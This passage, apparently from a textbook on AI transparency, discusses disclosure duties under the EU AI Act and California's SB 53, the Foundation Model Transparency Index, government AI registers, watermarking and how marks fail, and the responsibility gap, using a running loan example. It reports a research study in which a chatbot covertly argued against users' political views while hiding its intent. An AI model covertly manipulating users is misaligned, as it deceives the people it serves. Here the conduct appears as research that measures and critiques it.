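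California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes more of the documentation public. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks for each model, and state how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days. California's public records law does not cover these confidential submissions.

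| | The public | Downstream companies | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of training content | Capabilities, limits, integration requirements, type and origin of training data | On request, also design choices, amount of data, computing power and energy use |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Nothing more, though it encourages publication | The items marked for them, and further necessary information on request | The items marked for them, on request |
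| California's SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model; from large developers, also a risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing separate | Critical safety incidents; from large developers, also summaries of risks from internal use |

These duties would do little for the decorator. The vendor's model only scores borrowers, so it is not a general-purpose model. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An unfair lending model could harm many people without coming close to those thresholds.

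The European rules can also leave the public with little information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. For each kind of content, OpenAI ticks the highest of three size ranges: more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The top range has no upper limit, so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would both fall within it.

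The only dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. When asked whether it had commercial licences from copyright holders, it ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. In its 2025 template, the Commission asked large providers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they had crawled, by volume of content. OpenAI instead gave categories such as academic repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". A newspaper could not tell from these whether OpenAI had used its articles. OpenAI also does not explain on the form why the crawling period starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed.

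The summary does contain some useful facts. ChatGPT users can learn that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations, subject to their privacy settings, and website owners can learn which crawler to block. OpenAI also identifies three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data. Without the legal duty, OpenAI might not have published these facts in one place.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

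Researchers at several universities have compared developers' disclosures since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, giving a point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough. They use "foundation model" for roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects.

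One indicator, for example, is whether a company measures and discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses to evaluate the model. A high score is weak evidence of a model's ability if the model was trained on the test questions. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap.

Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

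Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored best, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download was a less reliable sign of transparency. People can download and run a model without knowing what data it learned from. Among the companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

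The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement, though Wan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of earlier progress. According to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it made several of them harder to satisfy. The group of companies also changed, and newcomers such as xAI lowered the average.

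Other evidence of a decline is stronger. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and their losses ranged from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, a spread that a stricter test would not easily explain. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. These reports had produced much of the improvement in 2024, when companies used them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

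Every indicator has the same weight, so disclosing how much water a training run consumed earns as many points as disclosing who tested the model for risks before release. The index counts only public information, so a company that gave the AI Office complete documentation in confidence would gain no points for it. The December 2025 edition is the most recent, but some citations date it to 2026, when Wan and colleagues published it in a journal.

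### Public registers of government AI

Some governments now list the AI systems they use in public registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. Canada's federal government released its first register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry. They counted what the register records and coded the descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the judgement left to staff.

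About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many of them search, summarise or translate documents. About 44% were still in development and 39% in use. Departments had built 43% themselves and bought 38% from outside vendors. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, more than any other vendor. About a fifth of the systems use personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries lack details of what data the system uses.

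Das and colleagues found much less about the people who work with the systems. Entries rarely include what training staff receive or how they should recognise a mistake. Many cover tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying documents, but contain nothing about errors. The most worrying example is a border agency tool called SSAName3, which helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller who reads it can't learn whether officers have to act on them.

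A system can also be missing from a register altogether. Canada's immigration department processes visa applications with a tool called Chinook, which has attracted wide concern, but the register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues say it may be listed under another name. The department has said that Chinook, which is based on a spreadsheet, does not use AI, and that might explain the gap. If so, this supports their broader point that whoever defines "AI" for a register also decides which systems the public can hold officials to account for.

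Das and colleagues studied the register and could not observe the systems in use, so staff may receive excellent training that no entry mentions. They also chose a framework that directs attention to training and discretion, so it is unsurprising that they found these omissions. A short entry seems adequate for a tool that transcribes meetings. Their criticism is much stronger for systems like SSAName3, where people need to know how to challenge a result. They say the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see the systems but cannot contest what they do.

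The United Kingdom's register, by contrast, follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in 2021. Public bodies complete a detailed form for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. They describe how staff use a tool's output, what training staff need and how people can appeal. These are largely the details that Das and colleagues found missing in Canada.

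However, public bodies were slow to fill in the British form. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register contained only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government said central departments would have to use the standard. Canada listed 409 systems at once, probably in part because its form required less information. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring a few lines for every system and the longer form for any system that affects people's rights or benefits.

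### Who reads the documents?

Kemper and Kolkman's central claim in *Transparent to whom?* (2019) is that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. They observe that guidelines for responsible data science regularly call for transparency without specifying who it is for. An organisation could share all its code, procedures and documentation and still fail to be transparent, because the relevant audience might not understand them.

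Kemper and Kolkman define an algorithmic model as a formal representation of something, which an observer can use to answer questions about that thing. What a model does therefore depends partly on the people and organisations that use it, and someone who studies only the code will miss that part. Publishing more of the model's internals cannot replace people who know how the organisation uses it and are willing to question it.

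Kemper and Kolkman also draw on glitch studies, a field that examines errors in digital technology. People tend to take a working system for granted, and an error makes them notice it. The decorator might never have thought about the bank's model if it had approved her loan. The mistaken payment record gives her a reason to look at the model critically, but not the skills or access to examine it. Kemper and Kolkman warn that even a critical audience can achieve only limited transparency.

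Past failures give the argument some support, since written rules evidently do not ensure that anyone checks the work. Guidelines on the proper use of models have existed since at least 1990, as Kemper and Kolkman point out, yet the UK government still had to cancel a railway franchise competition in 2012 after mistakes in its modelling.

Even so, documents can be useful when nobody outside the organisation reads them. Gebru and colleagues expected the makers of a dataset to learn from writing its datasheet. An employee who knows that a regulator might read a record may also write it more carefully. Kemper and Kolkman's claim is most convincing for accountability, which requires someone to answer to.

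Documentation for frontier models has a small, critical audience. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through it section by section for newsletter readers, but skipped a good deal because much of a system card is unsurprising material that must be included "in case something goes wrong". Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so that people can compare the evidence for different models' safety and find gaps in the reporting. The Transparency Index serves the same audience, and its 2025 edition took a team of researchers a year to produce.

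If the vendor of a credit-scoring model used by only a few banks published a model card, the card's only readers might be competitors and the occasional researcher. A wider audience would have to come from organisations such as a consumer group with the money to hire a statistician, or a regulator with staff who can test models.

### Reasons to withhold, and access in tiers

Organisations often have legitimate reasons to keep documents from some readers. The most common is to protect trade secrets. Companies might invest less in improving their models if rivals could freely copy the work. Article 53 protects trade secrets when providers share documentation with downstream companies. But the EU court held in the case about CK's credit score that a trade secret does not automatically override an applicant's right to an explanation.

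Security is a stronger reason for withholding information when publication would help someone cause harm. Kemper and Kolkman quote researchers who warn that publishing all of an algorithm's code may help people abuse it. These researchers say that even Reddit, which they count among the most transparent companies, keeps parts of its code closed for this reason. A detailed account of which requests Anthropic's safeguards fail to block would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Das and colleagues similarly accept that Canada may have been deliberately vague about its system for detecting prohibited items at airports.

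Privacy limits access to data more than access to documents. Researchers could check the credit model for bias much more thoroughly with the original borrower records, but these contain financial details about several hundred thousand people. Removing names may not protect them, because income and occupation can be enough to identify someone in a small town. The vendor could still publish a datasheet, since a datasheet describes the records as a whole.

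All three are reasons to keep information from *some* people, and an organisation can respect them by giving each audience a different level of access. The European rules for general-purpose models already work this way. In the loan case, the regulator might examine the training data and the formula under a duty of confidentiality, while the decorator and the bank receive only what they need. The vendor's rivals would learn very little.

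Tiered access can still become an excuse for publishing almost nothing. A provider that has given the AI Office full documentation might claim to be transparent even if its public summary lists only broad categories. Regulators can also end up with little information, because under Article 53 they receive the main documentation only if they ask for it. Kemper and Kolkman's argument about the need for a critical audience applies to regulators too, since an agency without enough skilled staff would struggle to assess what it receives.

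Article 53 gives independent researchers and journalists only the public summary, even though they may have more time and motivation than officials to find problems. Developers do invite outside evaluators to test their models, but they generally choose whom to invite, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited again may hesitate to publish harsh findings.

California's law addresses one of these weaknesses by requiring developers to disclose when they withhold information. A developer may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine.

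A regulator could do something similar for the decorator. She cannot read the vendor's confidential file, and she cannot tell whether anyone at the regulator has opened it. If the regulator published when it examined the credit model, what it asked and what it concluded about self-employed applicants, she could judge whether her case deserved a complaint, and the vendor's formula would remain secret.

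## Should people be told when they are dealing with AI?

Explanations and records are of little use to someone who doesn't know that an AI system is involved. The decorator probably wouldn't ask for the logic behind her score if she believed that the loan officer had simply read her application and turned her down. User awareness, people's knowledge that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content, is therefore a separate demand.

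Knowing that a system is AI is different from understanding how it works. Most people who use ChatGPT know that it is a machine but could not describe how it works. An engineer who could build a language model might exchange e-mails with an AI agent for a week and believe that a person was replying. Someone can also be aware of one system but not another. The decorator may know that the chat window on the bank's website is a machine but not that a different machine scored her.

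### Does the case for telling people survive routine use?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give several reasons for telling people when they are dealing with AI. People who know they are talking to a machine can make informed decisions about its output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. The Commission also hopes to reduce impersonation, fraud and large-scale manipulation. These aims rest on people's interests in not being deceived, in being able to refuse or contest what a machine does, and in judging how far to rely on it. These interests were easier to defend when people rarely talked to machines.

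Not disclosing a machine deceives people only if they would otherwise assume they are dealing with a person. Suppose customers know that 5% of a bank's chats are with machines. A notice then raises a customer's confidence that she is talking to a machine from 5% to near certainty. If the share is 95%, she learns almost nothing from the same notice, and "you are now talking to a member of staff" would be more informative. But the Commission points out that people who know that chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise one when they meet it. Routine use also doesn't excuse giving a chatbot a human name and photograph and having it promise to "ask a colleague". The argument from deception therefore remains strong for systems that could pass for people, but is weaker for others.

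A notice helps people refuse AI only if they have an alternative. Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the EU's main rules on awareness, does not give people a right to deal with a human instead. If every lender in the country used a scoring model, the decorator could avoid them only by not borrowing. A notice would still help her contest a decision, because once she knows that a model scored her, she can ask what logic it followed and check her payment record for mistakes. This reason for giving notice grows stronger as AI becomes routine, because there are more decisions to question.

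The argument from reliance weakens the most as AI use becomes routine. When chatbots were new, "this is AI" served as a rough warning that an answer might be invented. AI systems now differ so much in quality that the same words describe both a system that reads loan contracts accurately and one that makes up clauses. To judge how far to rely on an answer, people would need to know how often that system is wrong about that kind of question. People also stop seeing notices that appear everywhere, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

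### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It places some duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer it under their own name. It places others on deployers, who use a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The table follows the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. All four duties also have an exception for systems that the law allows for fighting crime, although a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still be identified as AI.

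| Paragraph | Who | Duty | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI | The fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person |
| 2 | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial | The system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter what the deployer put in |
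| 3 | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed that the system is operating | None |
| 4 | Deployers who make deepfakes, or publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the content is artificial | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes |

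Paragraph 1 would cover the bank's chatbot but not the model that scored the decorator. The European Commission reads "interact" as a two-way exchange and excludes decision-support systems that run in the background. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act entitles the decorator to learn that the chatbot is a machine, but she would have to rely on data protection law to learn that a machine scored her.

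In the Commission's view, the exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not. A provider can't comply by putting the notice only in the terms and conditions, by calling the system an "assistant", or by announcing that "services on this website use AI". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled or more vulnerable, such as in financial advice or complaint handling. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

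The Commission wants AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, to identify the person they act for as well as disclose that they are AI. If the decorator sent an agent to apply to five banks, the agent would have to tell any loan officer it dealt with that it was an AI system acting for her.

Under paragraph 3, a notice of AI use can contain very little. A shop that reads its customers' emotions from their faces has to tell them so, but the paragraph does not require it to say why, although data protection law does. Giving notice also does not make the practice lawful. The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, for example, even if the people there are told about it.

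For paragraph 4, the Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented customer praising a loan would count, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. This reading suits the purpose of preventing deception, since a fictitious customer can mislead people as well as a real one, but the word "existing" does not easily support it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

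A larger gap is that the labelling duty covers only deployers, and someone who makes a deepfake of a politician in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media is not a deployer. The system's provider still has to put a machine-readable mark in the file, but other users can't see it. Platforms that only distribute the deepfake have no duty under Article 50 to preserve the mark or show a label, though separate EU rules may lead very large platforms to label such material.

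Paragraph 5 requires all this information to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. This applies to each viewer separately, so a label shown only in the opening seconds of a video may not be enough if people are likely to join halfway through. Paragraph 6 leaves other transparency duties intact, and paragraph 7 provides for codes of practice. National authorities handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

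Only paragraph 2 came with a grace period. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text, including general-purpose systems, until 2 December 2026 to comply if those systems were on the market before 2 August. Providers of newer systems had to mark output from the start. Lawmakers said the delay was meant to let companies adapt without disrupting the market. Deployers got no extra time to add visible labels, but they do not have to label content generated before 2 August.

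### How machines mark content, and how the marks fail

The simplest technique is to attach *metadata*, a description stored in the file alongside the content. A provider can sign the metadata cryptographically so that software can detect changes to it. But a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and many programs discard metadata when they save or upload a file, so its absence reveals very little about where the content came from.

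A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for text. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model leans towards green. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text will contain about 50% green words. For a text of *n* words with *g* green ones, the detector calculates

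z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. Suppose the bank's chatbot writes a 200-word message with 130 green words. Then z is 30/√50, or about 4.2, and unmarked text would reach that score less than once in 50,000 times.

In a 20-word message with the same proportion, 13 words would be green and z would be 1.3. Chance alone produces at least 13 green words in about 13% of such messages, so the result would be inconclusive. Rewording also weakens the mark. If paraphrasing destroyed the pattern in half of the long message, about 115 green words would remain and z would fall to 2.1. Roughly 2% of unmarked texts score that high, so a university that treated such a score as proof would wrongly accuse about 200 of every 10,000 students who wrote their own essays.

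Providers can also keep a log of what their system generates, or a compact *fingerprint* of each output, and compare suspect content with these records. This works even if a file carries no mark. But the provider has to store records of what people made, which may be private, and an edited copy may no longer match. None of these techniques catches content from a system whose provider ignored the law. A forger might also copy a mark onto a genuine photograph to make people dismiss it as fake.

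The Act requires solutions to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission accepts metadata, which gives weaker protection, in a few closed settings such as a car's navigation system. It also requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks, because a mark is useless if nobody can read it. Common standards for detecting watermarks don't yet exist, so for now a provider may offer its own detector if it works with other providers' detectors. Viewers still have to decide to check a video, and they are least likely to do so when a fake is convincing.

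The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, published in June 2026, responds to these weaknesses by combining techniques. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, providers should use several layers of machine-readable marking, while deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts. The layers fail in different circumstances, so a screenshot that removes the metadata may leave the watermark in place. Layering protects better against accidental loss of marks than against a determined forger, who can attack each layer in turn.

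The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have assessed the code as adequate, and the Commission presents signing it as a legally certain way to show compliance. The European Parliament and Council are more guarded, noting in the July 2026 regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. In practice, authorities will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The code doesn't cover chatbots or emotion recognition. For those, providers and deployers have only the guidelines, which are also non-binding.

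### What disclosure does to trust and persuasion

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, including professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. Trust was 16% lower for a professor who disclosed using AI in grading, 18% lower for a company that disclosed using it in advertising and 20% lower for a graphic designer who disclosed using it.

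Disclosing the use of AI still reduced trust when Schilke and Reimann varied the wording, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to legitimacy, because work done with AI seems to depart from how such work ought to be done. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI.

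That last result doesn't guarantee that designers are better off disclosing. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 40. She does better by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and it may be far lower because the marks described above are so fragile. Designers who disclose then lose clients to those who use the same tools and hide it, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to last as a norm. Requiring everyone to disclose would at least remove the advantage of silence, provided that someone can detect violations.

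The fall in trust is sometimes justified, however. Students have good reason to trust a professor less if she let a machine grade their essays without checking the results, though it is unfair that a colleague who did the same in secret keeps their full trust. The experiments also took place when using AI at work was fairly new, and the penalty may shrink as the practice becomes ordinary. They are more relevant to workplace rules than to Article 50, which mostly leaves people free to use AI as a tool without mentioning it. For example, paragraph 1 would not apply if the loan officer had an AI system draft his letter to the decorator, then reviewed it and sent it under his own name.

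Lawmakers hope that labels on AI-generated content will make people harder to manipulate. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

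This result is discouraging for anyone who expects a label to protect people from AI persuasion. But people may have responded reasonably, since the quality of an argument about college sports doesn't depend on who wrote it. The label in the experiment also described the model as an expert, which could have given the message some authority. Deepfakes differ from arguments because a video is evidence that something happened only if it is genuine. A viewer who believes the label on a fake speech therefore learns that the video is worthless as evidence. The experiment tested only policy arguments, so it doesn't show how well labels on deepfakes work.

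*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study of 3,160 people and a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The chatbot concealed its intention to persuade, but not the fact that it was a machine. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

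The study doesn't show that hidden persuasion is harmless, or that openness makes persuasion stronger. The open conversation was devoted to persuading people, while the covert arguments appeared only when the topic arose, so the amount of argument probably differed as well as the secrecy. The study also covered only one policy. Its design does expose a limit of paragraph 1, because a notice that "you are interacting with AI" would not have told these users what the chatbot was trying to do. Nor would it tell a bank's customers that its chatbot was steering them towards the bank's most profitable loan. The Commission's demand that agents identify whom they act for comes closer to what such customers need, but they could know that a chatbot works for the bank without knowing its instructions.

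### Is a notice owed if it changes nothing?

Labels may matter to some people even if their average effect on what people believe or do is near zero. A few readers may discount a labelled message while others give it more weight. A provider can't know in advance which customers would act differently if told, which is a practical reason for a general duty to label. Similarly, a bank should explain every refusal because it can't tell which ones are mistaken.

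Nearly everyone who saw a label in Gallegos and colleagues' study believed it. The true labels therefore succeeded if their purpose was to let people know who was addressing them, but failed if it was to weaken persuasion. When legislators give both reasons for a labelling law, it is hard to say whether the law works.

Suppose the bank's chatbot calls itself Emma and has a photograph of a smiling woman. The decorator, upset about the refusal, tells Emma about the illness that cost her two months' income. Emma replies kindly and gives her sound advice about reapplying. The decorator would have written the same words and followed the same advice if she had known that Emma was a machine. The bank still seems to have wronged her by leading her to believe that a person had listened to her. This is the respect-based argument for transparency at its most persuasive, and it doesn't depend on her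 behaving differently.

The argument is much weaker for the letter that the loan officer drafted with AI and then reviewed. He read it, agreed with it and signed it, so the decorator is right to think he is telling her something. She might be curious about how he wrote it, but he hasn't misled her about who vouches for it. A company's duty regardless of consequences is mainly not to let a machine pass for a person. Requiring it to disclose more about its use of AI needs a practical justification, such as helping someone contest a decision.

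Article 50 makes a similar distinction for published text. A newspaper that prints an AI-written report on interest rates must label it unless a human has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission expects the reviewer to at least check the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the label is required again. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Readers may never learn whether a journalist wrote the report, but they should be able to find out whom to contact if a figure is wrong.

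## Does transparency depend on someone being responsible?

Information seems to be of little use unless someone is responsible for it. A newspaper reader who finds a wrong figure, for example, needs someone to contact. In their study of AI documents, Sebastião and Dias likewise write that the logic of transparency "is linked to the attribution of responsibility", meaning that people who understand how a system works can identify who is responsible for malfunctions or malpractice.

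Sebastião and Dias credit Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford with the idea that transparency leads to accountability. *Seeing without knowing* does describe this reasoning, but in order to criticise it. According to the reasoning, observing a system gives people insight into it, and that insight gives them the knowledge they need to hold it accountable. Ananny and Crawford object that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Sebastião and Dias mention this criticism later in their article but still rely on the link between transparency and accountability.

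### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence about attributing responsibility could mean at least four things, and each needs its own argument.

| Claim | What it would mean in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Purpose: transparency is justified because it lets people attribute responsibility | The bank should explain the score of 540 so that someone can establish who is to blame if it is wrong |
| Knowledge: people cannot attribute responsibility without the knowledge that transparency gives | Nobody can say whether the loan officer, the bank or the vendor is responsible until they know how the model produced the score |
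| Bearer: a duty of transparency needs a named bearer | "Someone should explain the score" imposes no duty until a rule says who |
| Content: a disclosure must say who is responsible | The refusal letter must tell the decorator who chose the training data and who set the cutoff at 600 |

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, a country could require banks' refusal letters to explain the decision but not to name who was responsible.

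### From the conditions of responsibility to a need for transparency

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for holding a person responsible, and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both to Aristotle. The person must originate the action and have enough control over it (the control condition), and must know what they are doing (the knowledge condition). Aristotle says people can be ignorant of the instrument they are using, among other things, and Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected this kind of ignorance. A banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing credit does not know his instrument well enough, and so in a sense does not know what he is doing.

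An argument from these conditions to transparency could run as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing.
2. To attribute responsibility fairly, others must therefore establish who had control and who knew what.
3. When an AI system is opaque, its users may lack the knowledge that premise 1 requires, and investigators may be unable to establish the facts that premise 2 requires.
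4. Transparency supplies what is missing in both cases.
5. So people need transparency to attribute responsibility fairly for what an AI system does.
6. Transparency is worth having only because it allows this attribution.
7. So where nobody can be responsible, transparency has no point.

Steps 1 to 5 support the knowledge claim but not the purpose claim, which first appears at step 6. Responsibility may require transparency even if transparency has many other uses, just as surgeons need clean water but people who live far from any surgeon still need it to drink.

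Step 3 also combines two problems that arise at different times. If the loan officer has no explanation when he refuses the loan, he may not be responsible for what is wrong with the refusal, and logs that reach the regulator later don't change that. The second problem arises a year later, when the officer may be fully responsible but nobody can prove it because the regulator has no logs showing what he knew.

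Under Premise 1, people can still be responsible for their own ignorance. A driver who never has the brakes checked can't excuse a crash by saying he didn't know they were worn. Similarly, if a bank buys a model nobody can explain when it could have bought one its staff understood, that decision may make it responsible for results it didn't foresee.

### The responsibility gap

Machines that learn make it harder to trace responsibility back to an earlier decision. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, whether written or commonly understood, transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the device will do.

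On this account, documentation can make someone responsible as well as reveal who already is. If the vendor warned in its model card that scores for self-employed people were unreliable, and the bank relied on those scores anyway, the bank would take on much of the responsibility for the results. A vendor may therefore have a selfish reason to disclose its model's weaknesses.

No manual can list everything a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses an important meeting, and the delay causes a large financial loss. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control over a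 machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Society can either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The argument fits the loan case less well. The vendor trained its model before selling it, so the bank could have tested the same version that scored the decorator. The bank does face another difficulty Matthias describes, that nobody can look up what a neural network has stored as they could with the written rules of an older expert system. But the bank doesn't need to look inside the model to measure how often it misjudges self-employed borrowers, at least among those the bank has approved. Matthias also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

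Philosophers still disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places "fatalists", who think nobody can close it, at one end of the debate and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty, at the other. If the fatalists were right about credit models, step 7 would imply that the bank had no reason to explain the decorator's score. That seems backwards, because when nobody can be blamed for a wrong score, the bank's staff have less reason to look for the mistake, and the decorator has a greater need to look for it herself.

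### Why the person who decides needs reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) propose closing the responsibility gap by leaving the final decision to a person and telling that person the reasons for the system's recommendation. They use "responsibility" mainly to mean being someone whom others can fittingly blame or praise.

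Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. Herbert is to blame if he rejects April because of her race and gender, but perhaps nobody is if a fully automated system rejects her for the same reasons. They think having someone to blame matters partly because people who can be blamed have an incentive to decide carefully. They also think it matters for justice, because people built and used the system that harmed April. Unlike someone harmed by a natural disaster, she should be able to demand that somebody admit the wrong and make amends.

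Baum and colleagues argue that the developer, or the manager who bought the system, may not be to blame for a bad decision. Even a thoroughly tested system can go wrong when unusual features of a case coincide, and nobody may have been able to foresee this. The system might even be the least biased one anyone could build. They would therefore have Herbert make the decision, with the system only advising him.

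Herbert's involvement is not enough to make him responsible. Someone who flips a switch and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault knows that she is turning on a light but not that she is harming anyone. If Herbert follows the biased recommendation of an accredited system, he likewise knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation might alert him. If he learned that the system had given weight to April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood were Black.

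Herbert needs the system's reasons most when he disagrees with it. Suppose he ranks April among the three best candidates and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing which, Herbert can only choose arbitrarily between his judgment and the system's. If they agree, its advice changes nothing. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is either pointless or undermines the responsibility of the person who receives it.

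This slightly overstates the problem, since agreement can reassure a hesitant manager, and Baum and colleagues accept that a system's track record can sometimes settle a disagreement. A more practical worry is that an explanation might make Herbert easier to blame without improving his choices, if it only makes him more inclined to follow the system, as happened in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

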